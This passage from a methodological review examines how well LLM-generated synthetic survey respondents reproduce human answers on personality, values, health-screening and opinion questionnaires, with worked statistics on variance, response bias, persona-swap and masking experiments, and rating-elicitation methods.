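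### Twins with more relevant information

Demographics are weak evidence about personality, so adding other information about a person should help. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested this with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire from a dataset of 2,058 Americans and a 60-item one from 702 participants in a study of the COVID-19 pandemic. They built digital twins of the respondents with four models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, and varied the information in each prompt. Twins given only demographics were among the least accurate. Twins also given the person's answers to scales closely related to the Big Five did nearly as well as twins given everything known about the person.

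Even so, the twins' answers varied substantially less than people's. Zhang and Ma also regressed each twin's error, its answer $T$ minus the person's answer $H$, on the person's answer. The slopes were negative in all conditions, meaning that twins answered too low for people with high scores and too high for people with low ones. The slope equals

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,H)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)}-1.$$

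A respondent who gives the same answer for everyone has a slope of −1. For a perfect guesser, the covariance equals the between-persona variance, so the slope is $R^2-1$. A model that draws at random from the correct distribution for each profile has the same slope, because the randomness is unrelated to the person. A negative slope therefore shows that the model lacks information about the person, but the direct comparison of spread is needed to tell whether its answers are too narrow.

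Stretching the twins' answers to fit the human distribution lowered their correlation with the matching people's answers in every condition Zhang and Ma tried. This is unsurprising, because the procedure involved assigning answers at random.

On the 44-item questionnaire, more than half of the items also differed significantly between twins and people in how they related to their trait, often because they were more tightly linked to the rest of their scale in the twins. As with the work questionnaires, a twin that gave one answer typical of a trait was too likely to give the others.

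### Too much variation on a yes-or-no questionnaire

A questionnaire without intermediate answers can make a model's answers vary more than people's. Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, used an abbreviated Eysenck questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no items. Its four scales, each with six items and scored from 0 to 6, measure extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (impulsiveness and difficulty with rules) and "lie" (how favourably people present themselves). GPT-4o first wrote descriptions of 826 Spanish students, matched to a real sample in size, age and gender, and then answered as each of them.

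| Scale | Real students, mean (SD) | GPT-4o, mean (SD) | Ratio of SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) | 1.46 |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) | 1.26 |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) | 0.88 |
| Lie (reversed in the Spanish version) | 3.29 (1.61) | 0.61 (0.60) | 0.37 |

GPT-4o's extraversion scores are spread almost as widely as possible. With a mean of 2.21, the SD would be $\sqrt{2.21\times(6-2.21)}=2.89$ if every persona scored either 0 or 6, and the actual SD was 2.67. Most personas must therefore have scored as complete introverts or complete extraverts.

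Best guesses can produce this pattern. Suppose people with a certain profile have a 40 percent chance of giving the extraverted answer to each of six two-choice items. Their average score is 2.4, but a model that always gives the likelier answer scores 0. On a five-point scale, the same model could express mild introversion with a 2 or a 3. Best guesses can therefore narrow the scores on five-point scales and widen them on two-choice questionnaires.

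Stereotypes widened the differences in scores further. Business students averaged 4.99 on extraversion, while arts and design students averaged 0.69. On neuroticism, arts and design students averaged 5.86 out of 6 with an SD of only 0.41, so nearly all of them scored at or near the maximum. Based on the published group averages, field of study alone explains about 23 percent of the variance in the synthetic extraversion scores. Gender had a more realistic effect. Women scored 0.58 points higher than men on neuroticism in the real sample and 0.85 points higher in the synthetic one.

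The lie scale shows the opposite problem. The Spanish version reverses the scoring, so a low score means that respondents present themselves very favourably. The published Spanish scores are inconsistent, since the overall average is given as 0.61 but the averages for the five fields of study combine to about 1.6. Both values are still well on the flattering side of the human mean. The results are clearer in five other languages, where the personas averaged between 5.83 and 5.96 out of 6, with SDs between 0.22 and 0.54, so nearly every persona gave the approved answer to nearly every item. Without a persona, GPT-4o's averages in these languages were lower, between 4.80 and 5.54, and its answers varied more.

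A pull toward the midpoint cannot explain scores at the very end of a scale, and a preference for socially approved answers does not explain the other scales well. The students GPT-4o simulated were less extraverted and more neurotic than real students, although Petrov and colleagues and Carpi and De Vincenzo both found that earlier OpenAI models leaned toward extraversion.

### Values

Synthetic answers to value questionnaires can be partly realistic. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) used a 57-item questionnaire with a six-point scale to measure 19 values, such as caring for others, tolerance, tradition and power. In people, these values form a circle in which neighbours, such as independence and novelty, tend to go together and values on opposite sides, such as novelty and conformity, tend to conflict. The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural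 groups, and the synthetic data from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

Without a persona, the answers hardly varied, and GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, whereas people rank it 16th. The best results came from "value anchoring", which tells the model to answer as a person who holds one value, such as protecting the environment. With this prompt, the rankings of the 19 values correlated with the human ranking at 0.75 to 0.85.

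The anchored answers also reproduced the circle. Rozen and colleagues turned the correlations between values into a map and measured its squared distance from the human map. The distance was 0.10 to 0.23 with anchors, 0.15 to 0.75 with demographic personas, and 0.42 to 0.92 with no persona.

The anchors themselves explain much of this success. In five of the six models, a value's score fell with its distance from the anchor, roughly as a cosine wave. Suppose that a persona anchored at angle $a$ on the circle scores the value at angle $v$ as $\cos(v-a)$. If the anchors are evenly spread around the circle, the correlation between two values $v$ and $w$ across personas is

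$$r_{vw}=\cos(v-w).$$

Neighbouring values then correlate strongly, values a quarter of the circle apart do not correlate, and opposite values correlate at −1. The models must have learned which values belong together, but the researchers created the variety among personas by choosing the anchors.

The study also does not show that the models' answers varied as much as people's, because rankings, correlations and alpha all stay the same if answers narrow evenly. The average scores instead suggest some exaggeration. The gap between the most and least important values was 2.2 points in the human data and 3.4 points in GPT-4's anchored answers at a temperature of 0. The models also gave the approved answers again. Four of the six ranked tolerance first, while people ranked it sixth, and all six rated power lower than people did.

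### Judgements about someone else

Models also lean toward favourable answers when the respondent is judging another person and has nothing to gain from looking good. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing for treatments that never happened. The physician either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the physician's motives and character on a six-point scale. They included two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, and five models answering as Germans described by age, gender and student status.

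The models generally agreed with people that reporting the fraud was better than silence, but they attributed purer motives to whistleblowers. Averaged across all conditions, the models rated the wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.91 points lower and hostility 1.07 points lower. In the smaller human sample, reporting the fraud did not change ratings of the wish to help, but it raised ratings of hostility by 0.66 points. All five models rated the wish to help higher for whistleblowers than for silent colleagues, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

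Each model gave the top score to all three items about acting from duty in 45 to 71 percent of its responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty score did not vary at all (SD = 0) when the physician reported to the hospital or the regulator. As on the lie scale, the answers clustered at the end of the scale rather than in the middle. Cronbach's alpha was 0.82 to 0.99 for the models and 0.82 to 0.97 for people, so it did not reveal this loss of variation.

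The personas made little difference. An age gap of 15.7 years changed a model's ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10, and student status had similarly small effects. In the European survey, by contrast, models exaggerated the importance of the persona. The small effects here may not be an error, though. The published human data do not include each participant's age or gender, so Wu and Dreher could not check how much these affect real people's ratings. A persona is also less obviously relevant to judging a stranger than to answering a question about the persona's own values.

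### Symptoms, drinking and lifestyle

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* that models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 gave more flattering answers when they could infer that someone was assessing their personality. The effect was larger in newer models. Telling a model about the assessment shifted its answer even to a single item. Reversing the wording of the items only halved the effect, so a habit of agreeing could not fully explain it.

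O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, looked for the same effect in four screening questionnaires. They cover anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), drinking (AUDIT) and lifestyle (FANTASTIC). Four OpenAI models answered as "a random member of the public", with no further details. They received either one item per request, which hid the purpose of the questionnaire, or all items together, with 100 trials of each kind. Higher scores mean more problems on the first three questionnaires and a healthier life on the fourth. GPT-4o's results were:

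| Questionnaire and range | Midpoint | Published human mean (SD) | One item at a time, mean (SD) | All items together, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 0–21 | 10.5 | about 3 (3.4) | 13.0 (0.8) | 7.6 (1.4) |
| Depression, 0–27 | 13.5 | about 3 (3.5) | 13.5 (1.4) | 7.3 (3.5) |
| Drinking, 0–40 | 20 | 3.8 (3.5) | 3.0 (0.9) | 2.7 (1.5) |
| Lifestyle, 0–100 | 50 | 73.9 (9.6) | 64.4 (3.6) | 72.6 (3.7) |

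The four models' answers became significantly healthier in 14 of the 16 comparisons when the items appeared together. The two exceptions were both on drinking, where GPT-4o's answers barely changed and GPT-4o mini's indicated more drinking.

GPT-4o's depression score started exactly at the midpoint and moved six points below it, while its lifestyle score started above the midpoint and moved further up, so the shift was not a pull toward the midpoint. Two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, scored 11.7 and 13.1 on drinking, below the midpoint of 20. O'Malley mistakenly describes these scores as well above the middle and uses them as part of the argument against midpoint answering. GPT-4o's scores near the bottom of the same scale still support that conclusion.

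It is less certain whether approval caused the shifts, because all 14 also brought the scores closer to the published human averages. A model that recognized the questionnaire and reproduced ordinary people's scores would have shifted in the same way. Salecha and colleagues' single-item result is better evidence for approval because it did not depend on adding other items, but it comes from a personality questionnaire.

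Even with all items together, GPT-4o reported more than twice as many symptoms of anxiety and depression as the published averages. If approval were the only influence, the scores should have been below average. Most people have few of these symptoms, so even moderate answers add up to an unusually high score. The comparison is rough because the human norms come from particular samples, such as German adults for anxiety, and the prompt did not specify the persona's country, age or sex.

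The SDs also need caution. When each item is sent in a separate request, the model may imagine a different member of the public each time, and unrelated answers partly cancel out in the total, which lowers the SD. When all items were sent together, the four models' SDs for anxiety were still only between 1.1 and 1.4, but GPT-4o's SD for depression equalled the human one. The models' SDs all measure variation across repeats of one prompt, not how the models treat different people.

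Zhang and Ma found a more extreme lean in twins with detailed personas. About 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario that psychologists use to study reluctance to cause harm by acting, even when doing nothing is riskier. For five of six models, only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins refused it. Accepting the vaccine is both the less risky choice and the approved one, and either could explain the result.

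### Separating a trait from a habit of answering high or low

A score can also reflect a respondent's preference for high or low numbers, regardless of the item's content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reverse-keyed items to separate this directional response bias from the trait.

Two items are enough to explain the method. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less. Let $\theta$ be the respondent's level of neuroticism on the five-point scale, $b$ the bias and $m=3$ the midpoint. Apart from random error, the answers to the forward and the reversed item are

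$$F=\theta+b,\qquad R=2m-\theta+b.$$

The trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Solving for both gives

$$\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m.$$

| "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The second row shows how a respondent seeking approval would answer. The method scores these answers as very low neuroticism, not as bias, because they follow the content of the items. The method also cannot detect a respondent who always picks the middle, as in the last row. The acquiescence index in the Lithuanian audit has the same limitation because it also averages forward and reversed answers. Directional bias is therefore separate from both approval seeking and central tendency responding.

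Across many respondents, the correlation $\rho$ between forward and reversed answers indicates whether people differ more in the trait or in bias. It is negative when they differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree with one item tend to disagree with the other, and positive when they differ mainly in bias. In this model, bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance between respondents.

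Meyer and colleagues applied the method to 56 models and 20,993 people with a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. For each trait, they averaged the forward and reversed items separately and correlated the two averages. The correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of those between models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. Some models leaned high and others low, so a general tendency to agree cannot be the cause. Proprietary models were less biased on average than open ones, but still showed bias.

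These biases also make alpha misleading. Meyer and colleagues added 24 risk-attitude instruments and compared how strongly the items within each one correlated. In models, the average correlation between items fell steadily as the share of reversed items rose ($r=-0.95$ across instruments). Their alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when nearly all items were worded in the same direction, but the items barely correlated when half were reversed. The link was much weaker in people ($r=-0.41$).

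This study compares models, not personas. Each model answered once, at temperature 0 and without a persona, and counted as one respondent. The 81 to 90 percent therefore cannot be applied to a synthetic sample from one model. If that model has the same bias for every persona, the bias shifts all answers equally and does not add to the differences between personas.

A preference for low numbers affects comparisons of averages, particularly on questionnaires without reversed items. The anxiety and depression questionnaires in O'Malley's study have none, so a lower total might reflect either fewer symptoms or that preference. However, lifestyle scores in the study rose while symptom scores fell, which a preference for low numbers would not explain.

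## Experiments that change the persona

Managers tend to be older than their staff and more often have a degree. If synthetic managers answer differently from other personas, a regression can only partly separate the effects of job, age and degree. An experiment can separate them by changing one attribute of the persona while keeping the questionnaire and the rest of the prompt fixed. The researcher then runs the model again and attributes any change in the answers to that attribute.

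It is close to impossible to make a nurse a manager without changing anything else in her life. In a language model's prompt, it is easy to change the persona's job and leave the other details alone. The result describes how the model uses the text of the persona, not how promotion affects nurses. The experiment also needs a baseline, because many models change some of their answers even when the prompt stays the same.

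Such experiments can also test explanations for narrow answers. If a model gives moderate answers only because the persona contains too little information, adding the right facts should produce the missing extreme answers.

### Swapping one attribute

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė swapped the gender, the role or the education on the profiles of their 100 Lithuanian employees and had all 37 models answer again. They measured the average change on each of the 12 subscales in units of the human SD, so that it could be compared with the differences between real groups of employees.

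| Attribute swapped | Change in the models' answers (range across models) | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Role: manager or not | 0.49 (0.18 to 0.98) | 0.46 |
| Education: university or secondary | 0.33 (0.14 to 0.64) | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.15) | None detected |

When the persona's role or education changed, the answers moved in the same direction as the human difference in more than 99 percent of comparisons. On average the models did not exaggerate these differences, although some did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's role effect averaged 0.98 and reached 1.38 on one performance subscale, where real managers and other employees differ by 0.64.

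The human figures for education and gender are uncertain. Only 15 of the employees had secondary education, so chance would produce an average difference of about 0.2 even if education had no effect. None of the 12 education differences was significant after correction for multiple testing. The survey of 263 people was also too small to detect a gender difference of 0.06 SDs, so the models' small gender effect may be a minor stereotype or may be correct.

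The figure for role is firmer, but the match between 0.49 and 0.46 is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because the two numbers measure slightly different things. The human difference of 0.46 includes everything that distinguishes managers from other employees, such as age, education and years in the job, while the swap changes only the role. If role alone accounts for, say, 0.35 of the human difference, a swap effect of 0.49 is an exaggeration, and the full gap between synthetic managers and other personas will be even larger once their other attributes add to it.

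### Two measures of the same swap

Researchers often report a paired effect size, $d_z$, for experiments in which each respondent answers twice. It divides the average change by the SD of the changes across personas, whereas the measure in the table divides it by the SD of real people's answers:

$$d_z=\frac{\text{average change}}{\text{SD of the changes}},\qquad \text{shift}=\frac{\text{average change}}{\text{SD of human answers}}.$$

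The two can rank attributes differently. Take four imaginary personas and a scale on which the human SD is 1 point:

| Attribute swapped | Change for each persona | Average change | SD of the changes | $d_z$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

Attribute B changes the answers four times as much as attribute A, but A has a much larger $d_z$ because its tiny effect is nearly the same for everyone. Language models are prone to such uniform reactions, so $d_z$ can make a trivial bias look serious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest $d_z$ for gender of all 37 models (0.40), although the swap moved its answers by only 0.10 human SDs. Averaged across models, role, education and gender rank in the same order on both measures (average $d_z$ of 1.07, 0.70 and 0.17), but the shift is needed to tell how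 far off a group's answers would be.

### Taking facts away

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also varied how much of the profile the models received. Their overall similarity score was 0.18 higher on average with the full eleven facts than with no profile, but it did not rise steadily. It averaged 0.67 with only gender and age, fell to 0.61 when role and education were added, and rose to 0.70 with the full profile. Oddly, role and education had the largest swap effects, yet adding them made the samples less realistic. A model with only four facts may put too much weight on the informative ones, but the score is also noisy, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

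In their masking experiment, Suchecki and Florès removed facts more selectively. For each of the 15 questions from the European Social Survey, they ranked the 31 persona attributes by how much each improved the prediction of GPT-5-mini's answers, averaged over many orders of adding the attributes, and then withheld the top three. For life satisfaction, these were feelings about household income, health and main activity. For personal responsibility for climate change, they were the importance of caring for nature, helping others and understanding different people.

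A shorter prompt might change the answers by itself, so they withheld the facts in two ways. In one version they deleted the three lines, and in the other they kept the lines but replaced each value with "not recorded". The same 1,000 personas answered with the full profile and with both shortened ones. In units of human variance, the results were:

| | Full persona | Lines deleted | Values "not recorded" |
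|---|---|---|---|
| Persona part | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Remainder | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Total variance | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |

Withholding three of the 31 attributes removed about half of the variation that came from the persona. The two prompts differ so little in length that length cannot be the main cause of this drop. Withholding the attributes changed 53 percent of individual answers, compared with about 30 percent when the model answered the same prompt again.

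The remainder is the most informative row. If a model drew its answers at random from the right distribution, the missing facts would add uncertainty. The 0.2 lost from the persona part would reappear as variation among personas with the same remaining profile, roughly doubling the remainder. In GPT-5-mini the remainder hardly changed. The model answered as firmly from 28 facts as from 31, so the total variation in its answers fell.

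GPT-5-mini relied somewhat more on the remaining 28 attributes when the other three were withheld. Those 28 explained 0.184 of the variation in its answers to the full personas and 0.230 when the personas contained nothing else. This increase of 0.046 made up for only about a fifth of what the three withheld attributes had contributed.

In an earlier run, Suchecki and Florès withheld only the leading attribute, and the second-ranked one became the best predictor on 13 of the 15 questions. They regard this as their most direct evidence that the model works through an ordered list of cues and moves to the next when one is missing. But removing the top attribute from a ranking always puts the second one first, even if the model uses the remaining attributes just as it did before. The comparison of 0.184 with 0.230 is better evidence of substitution, because it shows that the same attributes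 gained weight.

The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On life satisfaction and on loyalty to leaders, the persona part fell to about a tenth of its former size, so the three withheld facts had accounted for nearly all of it. On both immigration questions it grew, by 11 to 26 percent, and the importance of trying new things became the leading predictor. The model's answers to the same question can evidently depend on quite different facts, according to which ones the researcher includes.

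### Adding facts and changing the instructions

Song and Hong had the opposite aim, to recover answers that were missing. Their Korean personas almost never answered "not at all" to questions about digital skills, and they preregistered three changes that might fix this:

- They removed the instruction not to guess from stereotypes, which might have kept the model from describing an old, poorly educated persona as unskilled.
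- They reversed the order of the answer categories, in case the model avoided the lowest category because of its position in the list.
- They added facts about access to devices and use of digital services, copied from real participants with matching demographics. None of these facts came from the 14 skill questions themselves.

| Share of "not at all" | Computer items | Mobile items |
|---|---|---|
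| Real participants | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| Original prompt | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Without the stereotype instruction | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Categories in reverse order | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| With added facts | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Only the added facts made a noticeable difference, and even then the share was less than a tenth of the human one. No persona under any of the three changes answered "not at all" to every item, though 14 percent of real adults did so for computers.

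Missing information might still explain this result if the added facts were too vague. Song and Hong therefore looked at the 25 personas whose added facts included not having used the internet in the past month. These personas answered "not at all" to 17 percent of the computer items and "not really" to 75 percent. The 374 real participants who had also not used the internet answered "not at all" 78 percent of the time. The comparison is exploratory and includes only 25 personas, but a gap of 61 points is too large to attribute to the sample size.

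A tendency to avoid the end of the scale fits this result better than most explanations of narrow answers, which predict the opposite. When nearly four in five answers from a group are "not at all", that answer is the best guess about any member and the one most likely to match. Sharpening would make it more common, and a model that cannot draw at random should settle on it. Under any of these explanations, a model that had learned how such people answer would choose "not at all" almost every time.

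A less interesting possibility is that gpt-oss-120b did not infer that the person never used a computer. The added text listed the devices a person had but never stated that someone had no computer. A person who stays off the internet could still type documents, and the model's answers may reflect that. Testing a persona that states "has never used a computer" would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have done so.

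### Party, rare groups and the order of the facts

Political surveys offer a harder test of how a model combines attributes, because one attribute, party, is so informative. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models predict respondents' answers to 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. A model might answer correctly by inferring an opinion from the whole profile, reproducing material it memorized in training, or applying a stereotype of Democrats and Republicans.

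They conclude that the models mostly rely on partisan stereotypes. Party dominated the predictions on every issue, and there was much less evidence that the models used the rest of the profile accurately. Party is the best single clue to many Americans' opinions, so relying on it becomes a mistake only when the other attributes suggest a different answer. The models performed much worse for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. This is a problem for the method, because much of its appeal lies in simulating hard-to-reach groups.

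In the study by Taday Morocho and colleagues, personas also distorted the answers for underrepresented groups disproportionately, although they barely changed the answers to most of the 31 items. The study tested only two small models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, so larger ones may do better. Still, both studies suggest that an error that is harmless on average can be serious for a minority.

Shor and colleagues also changed only the order in which the prompt listed the facts about a respondent. The estimates of overall public opinion sometimes moved by double digits. Order could affect every experiment of this kind, since deleting or inserting a line also moves the others. The result also casts some doubt on the finding that personal values dominated in the European personas, because all 21 value items came directly before the question. The "not recorded" version of the masking experiment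 at least kept every line in its place.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

If a persona gave a model the outlook of an 80-year-old or a left-wing voter, the effect should also appear outside questionnaires. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* with seven open-weight models and eight personas, each defined by one attribute: male or female, young or old, left-wing or right-wing, and with or without a university education.

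Song and colleagues measured ten values, such as tradition and power, in two ways. The first was a standard value questionnaire, in 40-item and 21-item versions. The second used 104 real requests for advice or information, each with five ready-made replies. Earlier research had established which values each reply expresses by having people rate how close it was to their own thinking and comparing the ratings with their questionnaire scores. To get a second profile of the ten values, Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, with and without the persona, rather than having the models write their own replies.

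They then used cosine similarity to compare the changes each persona caused with the values of the corresponding group in the European Social Survey. A similarity of 1 means the ten values shifted in the same pattern as in people, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite pattern.

| | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Probability of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
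| Shifts in the human direction | 62 of 80 | 55 of 80 | 40 of 80 |

On the questionnaires, the personas mostly shifted the models' values as expected from real people, especially for age. The personas also changed the models' replies, but the direction of those shifts matched the real groups no more often than chance.

A likely reason is that questionnaire items make it clear what they measure. The models could usually identify which value an item was about, but were close to chance on the replies. An item about following customs is easy to connect with the description of an old person, much as the obedience question in the European study connected with "following rules". A reply to someone unsure whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend has no such link.

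The null result for the replies is less clear than it appears, because Song and colleagues compared each persona with no persona. Adding any persona may shift the replies in a common direction. Since men and women deviate from the average in opposite ways, a common shift would give one persona a positive similarity and the other a negative one of about the same size. The results closely fit this pattern, with similarities of −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one, and −0.69 for right-wing and 0.65 for left-wing. Comparing the male and female personas directly would cancel the common shift and might reveal a more human-like difference.

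### Exaggerated, matched or flattened

Researchers disagree about what models do to differences between groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models misportray and flatten identity groups. Shor and colleagues explain this as losing the diversity of views within a group and reducing its members to fixed traits. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues had already proposed a measure of caricature for open-ended answers. It scores how well a simulation captures individual variation and how strongly it exaggerates certain traits.

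Exaggeration also appears in the questionnaire studies. In the European study, the persona accounts for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's. In the study by Song and colleagues, personas shifted questionnaire values by 3 to 3.5 times the human amount. The Lithuanian swaps, however, matched the human differences or fell short of them.

Part of this dispute is only about terms. Flattening reduces differences within a group and exaggeration increases differences between groups, so a model can do both at once. But that does not explain why some studies find exaggerated gaps between groups and others don't.

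Much depends on the attribute. Suchecki and Florès divided the persona part of the variance among three kinds of information, again in units of human variance:

| Information in the persona | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Age, education, health and other circumstances | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

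The results for GPT-5-mini alone support all three positions. It underuses country, comes fairly close to people on circumstances, and exaggerates the role of values almost fivefold. The Lithuanian swaps covered only circumstances, which GPT-5-mini also gets roughly right. They did not include the employees' ratings of how relevant the changes at work were to them, which Gemini 3 Flash followed too closely on "I don't like changes". Swapping that rating would probably have shown a large exaggeration. The results also depend on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash overstates circumstances as well.

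How much a model's answers differ between profiles depends just as much on the question. Suchecki and Florès regressed each model's answers on the average human answer for the same profile. A slope of 1 means that differences between profiles are as large as in people. For Gemini the slope was 2.0 on trust in other people and 0.28 on interest in politics. GPT-5-mini ranged from 1.28 on obedience down to 0.21 on interest in politics. Gemini would therefore seem to stereotype in a study of trust but to ignore the persona in a study of political interest.

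Averaged over all 15 questions, the slopes were 1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini. They can match real people this well even though the models' persona part is much larger, because a slope only measures differences in the direction in which real people differ. The published slopes and correlations imply that such differences make up about 0.20 of GPT-5-mini's persona part of 0.47, almost exactly the human amount of 0.19. The other 0.27 separates personas whose real counterparts give much the same answers on average. For Gemini, the split is about 0.32 and 0.30. Much of the apparent exaggeration is therefore difference that the models invented, and shrinking all the gaps between groups by the same factor would not remove it.

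Finally, the choice of measure can change the conclusion even when the answers are the same. Gemini's 3.2 is a ratio of variances, so typical differences between personas are 1.8 times as large as in people. The factor of 3 to 3.5 for questionnaire values is already a ratio of differences, but it compares answers given with a persona to answers given without one, and may include the common shift.

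The choice of SD has an even larger effect. Suppose a synthetic sample shows the role difference of 0.49 human SDs from the Lithuanian swaps, but its own SD is half the human one. The difference is close to the human figure of 0.46 when measured in human SDs, but about twice that figure, 0.98, when measured in the sample's own SDs. With a third of the employees in management, role would explain about 5 percent of the variance among real people and 21 percent in the synthetic sample. The gap between the groups is the right size, but the answers are stereotyped by the usual definition because they vary too little within each group. A researcher without human data can calculate only the inflated figure of 0.98.

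## Experiments that change how the answer is given

A direct rating makes a language model reduce everything it has learned about people like the persona to one number. The model may have learned realistically how opinions vary but be unable to express that variation in a single rating. Researchers can test this by keeping the personas and questions the same and changing only how the model replies. Another way of answering should bring back the missing variation if the model has learned it, but will make little difference if it hasn't.

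### Written answers turned into ratings

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In each survey, 150 to 400 Americans (9,300 in total) had read about one product and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash received the participants' demographics and the same product descriptions, and answered in three ways.

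With direct rating, both models answered 3 most of the time, 2 or 4 occasionally, and 1 or 5 almost never. Most people had answered 4 or 5. The average product scored 4.0 with people and 2.96 with GPT-4o.

With follow-up rating, the model first wrote a short answer in its own words. A second copy of the model then converted this text into a number, using examples that showed which remarks deserve which rating.

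Semantic similarity rating also starts from a written answer, but it produces a probability for every scale point instead of a single number. It takes four steps:

1. The researcher writes five anchor statements, one for each scale point, ranging from a purchase being very unlikely to very likely.
2. An embedding model converts the written answer and the anchors into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
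3. The researcher calculates the cosine similarity $\gamma_r$ between the answer and the anchor for each scale point $r$.
4. The researcher subtracts the smallest similarity from all five and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_r=\frac{\gamma_r-\gamma_{\min}}{\sum_k(\gamma_k-\gamma_{\min})}.$$

Suppose a synthetic customer writes, "I'd probably try it if it isn't too expensive." With made-up similarities, the calculation looks like this:

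| Scale point | Similarity to the anchor | After subtracting 0.52 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 30% |

Without the subtraction, the probabilities would all be between 18 and 22 percent, because any two sentences about buying a product are fairly similar. Maier and colleagues repeated the procedure with six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

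They judged the methods by two measures. Distributional similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the human and synthetic ratings. The ranking score is the correlation between the products' average human and synthetic ratings, divided by the correlation between two halves of the human participants. The score is divided this way because the products' human averages were so close together (an SD of about 0.1) that even two groups of people would not rank them identically.

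| Method | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, Gemini | Ranking, GPT-4o | Ranking, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 0.39 | 82% | 80% |
| Follow-up rating | 0.72 | 0.59 | 85% | 92% |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 0.80 | 90% | 91% |

The similarity of the direct ratings is low because GPT-4o's answers were mostly in the wrong part of the scale, as well as too close together. If every synthetic answer were 3, the similarity would equal the share of people who answered 3 or lower, so one would expect 0.26 if 74 percent of people chose 4 or 5. By contrast, the narrow synthetic sample in the workplace example, which has the right mean, would score 0.75.

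Even so, the direct ratings ranked the products fairly well because the models occasionally answered 2 or 4. When the models received the description as plain text instead of an image, GPT-4o's direct ratings ranked the products better than semantic similarity rating did (90 against 83 percent). The written answers consistently improved the distribution, but not always the ranking. Telling the models to use the upper part of the scale improved the distribution only slightly and made the ranking worse.

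### Where the new spread comes from

In the example above, a single sentence produces ratings with a mean of 3.9 and an SD of 0.94. If every synthetic customer wrote exactly that sentence, the sample would still have an SD of 0.94. Semantic similarity rating creates much of its spread when it converts text to numbers, and the amount depends on the anchors. Some of this spread is reasonable, because a person who would tick 4 and a person who would tick 5 could both write the same sentence, but it does not represent disagreement between customers. The researcher can also widen or narrow the distribution by raising the probabilities to a power, although Maier and colleagues left the power at 1, which changes nothing.

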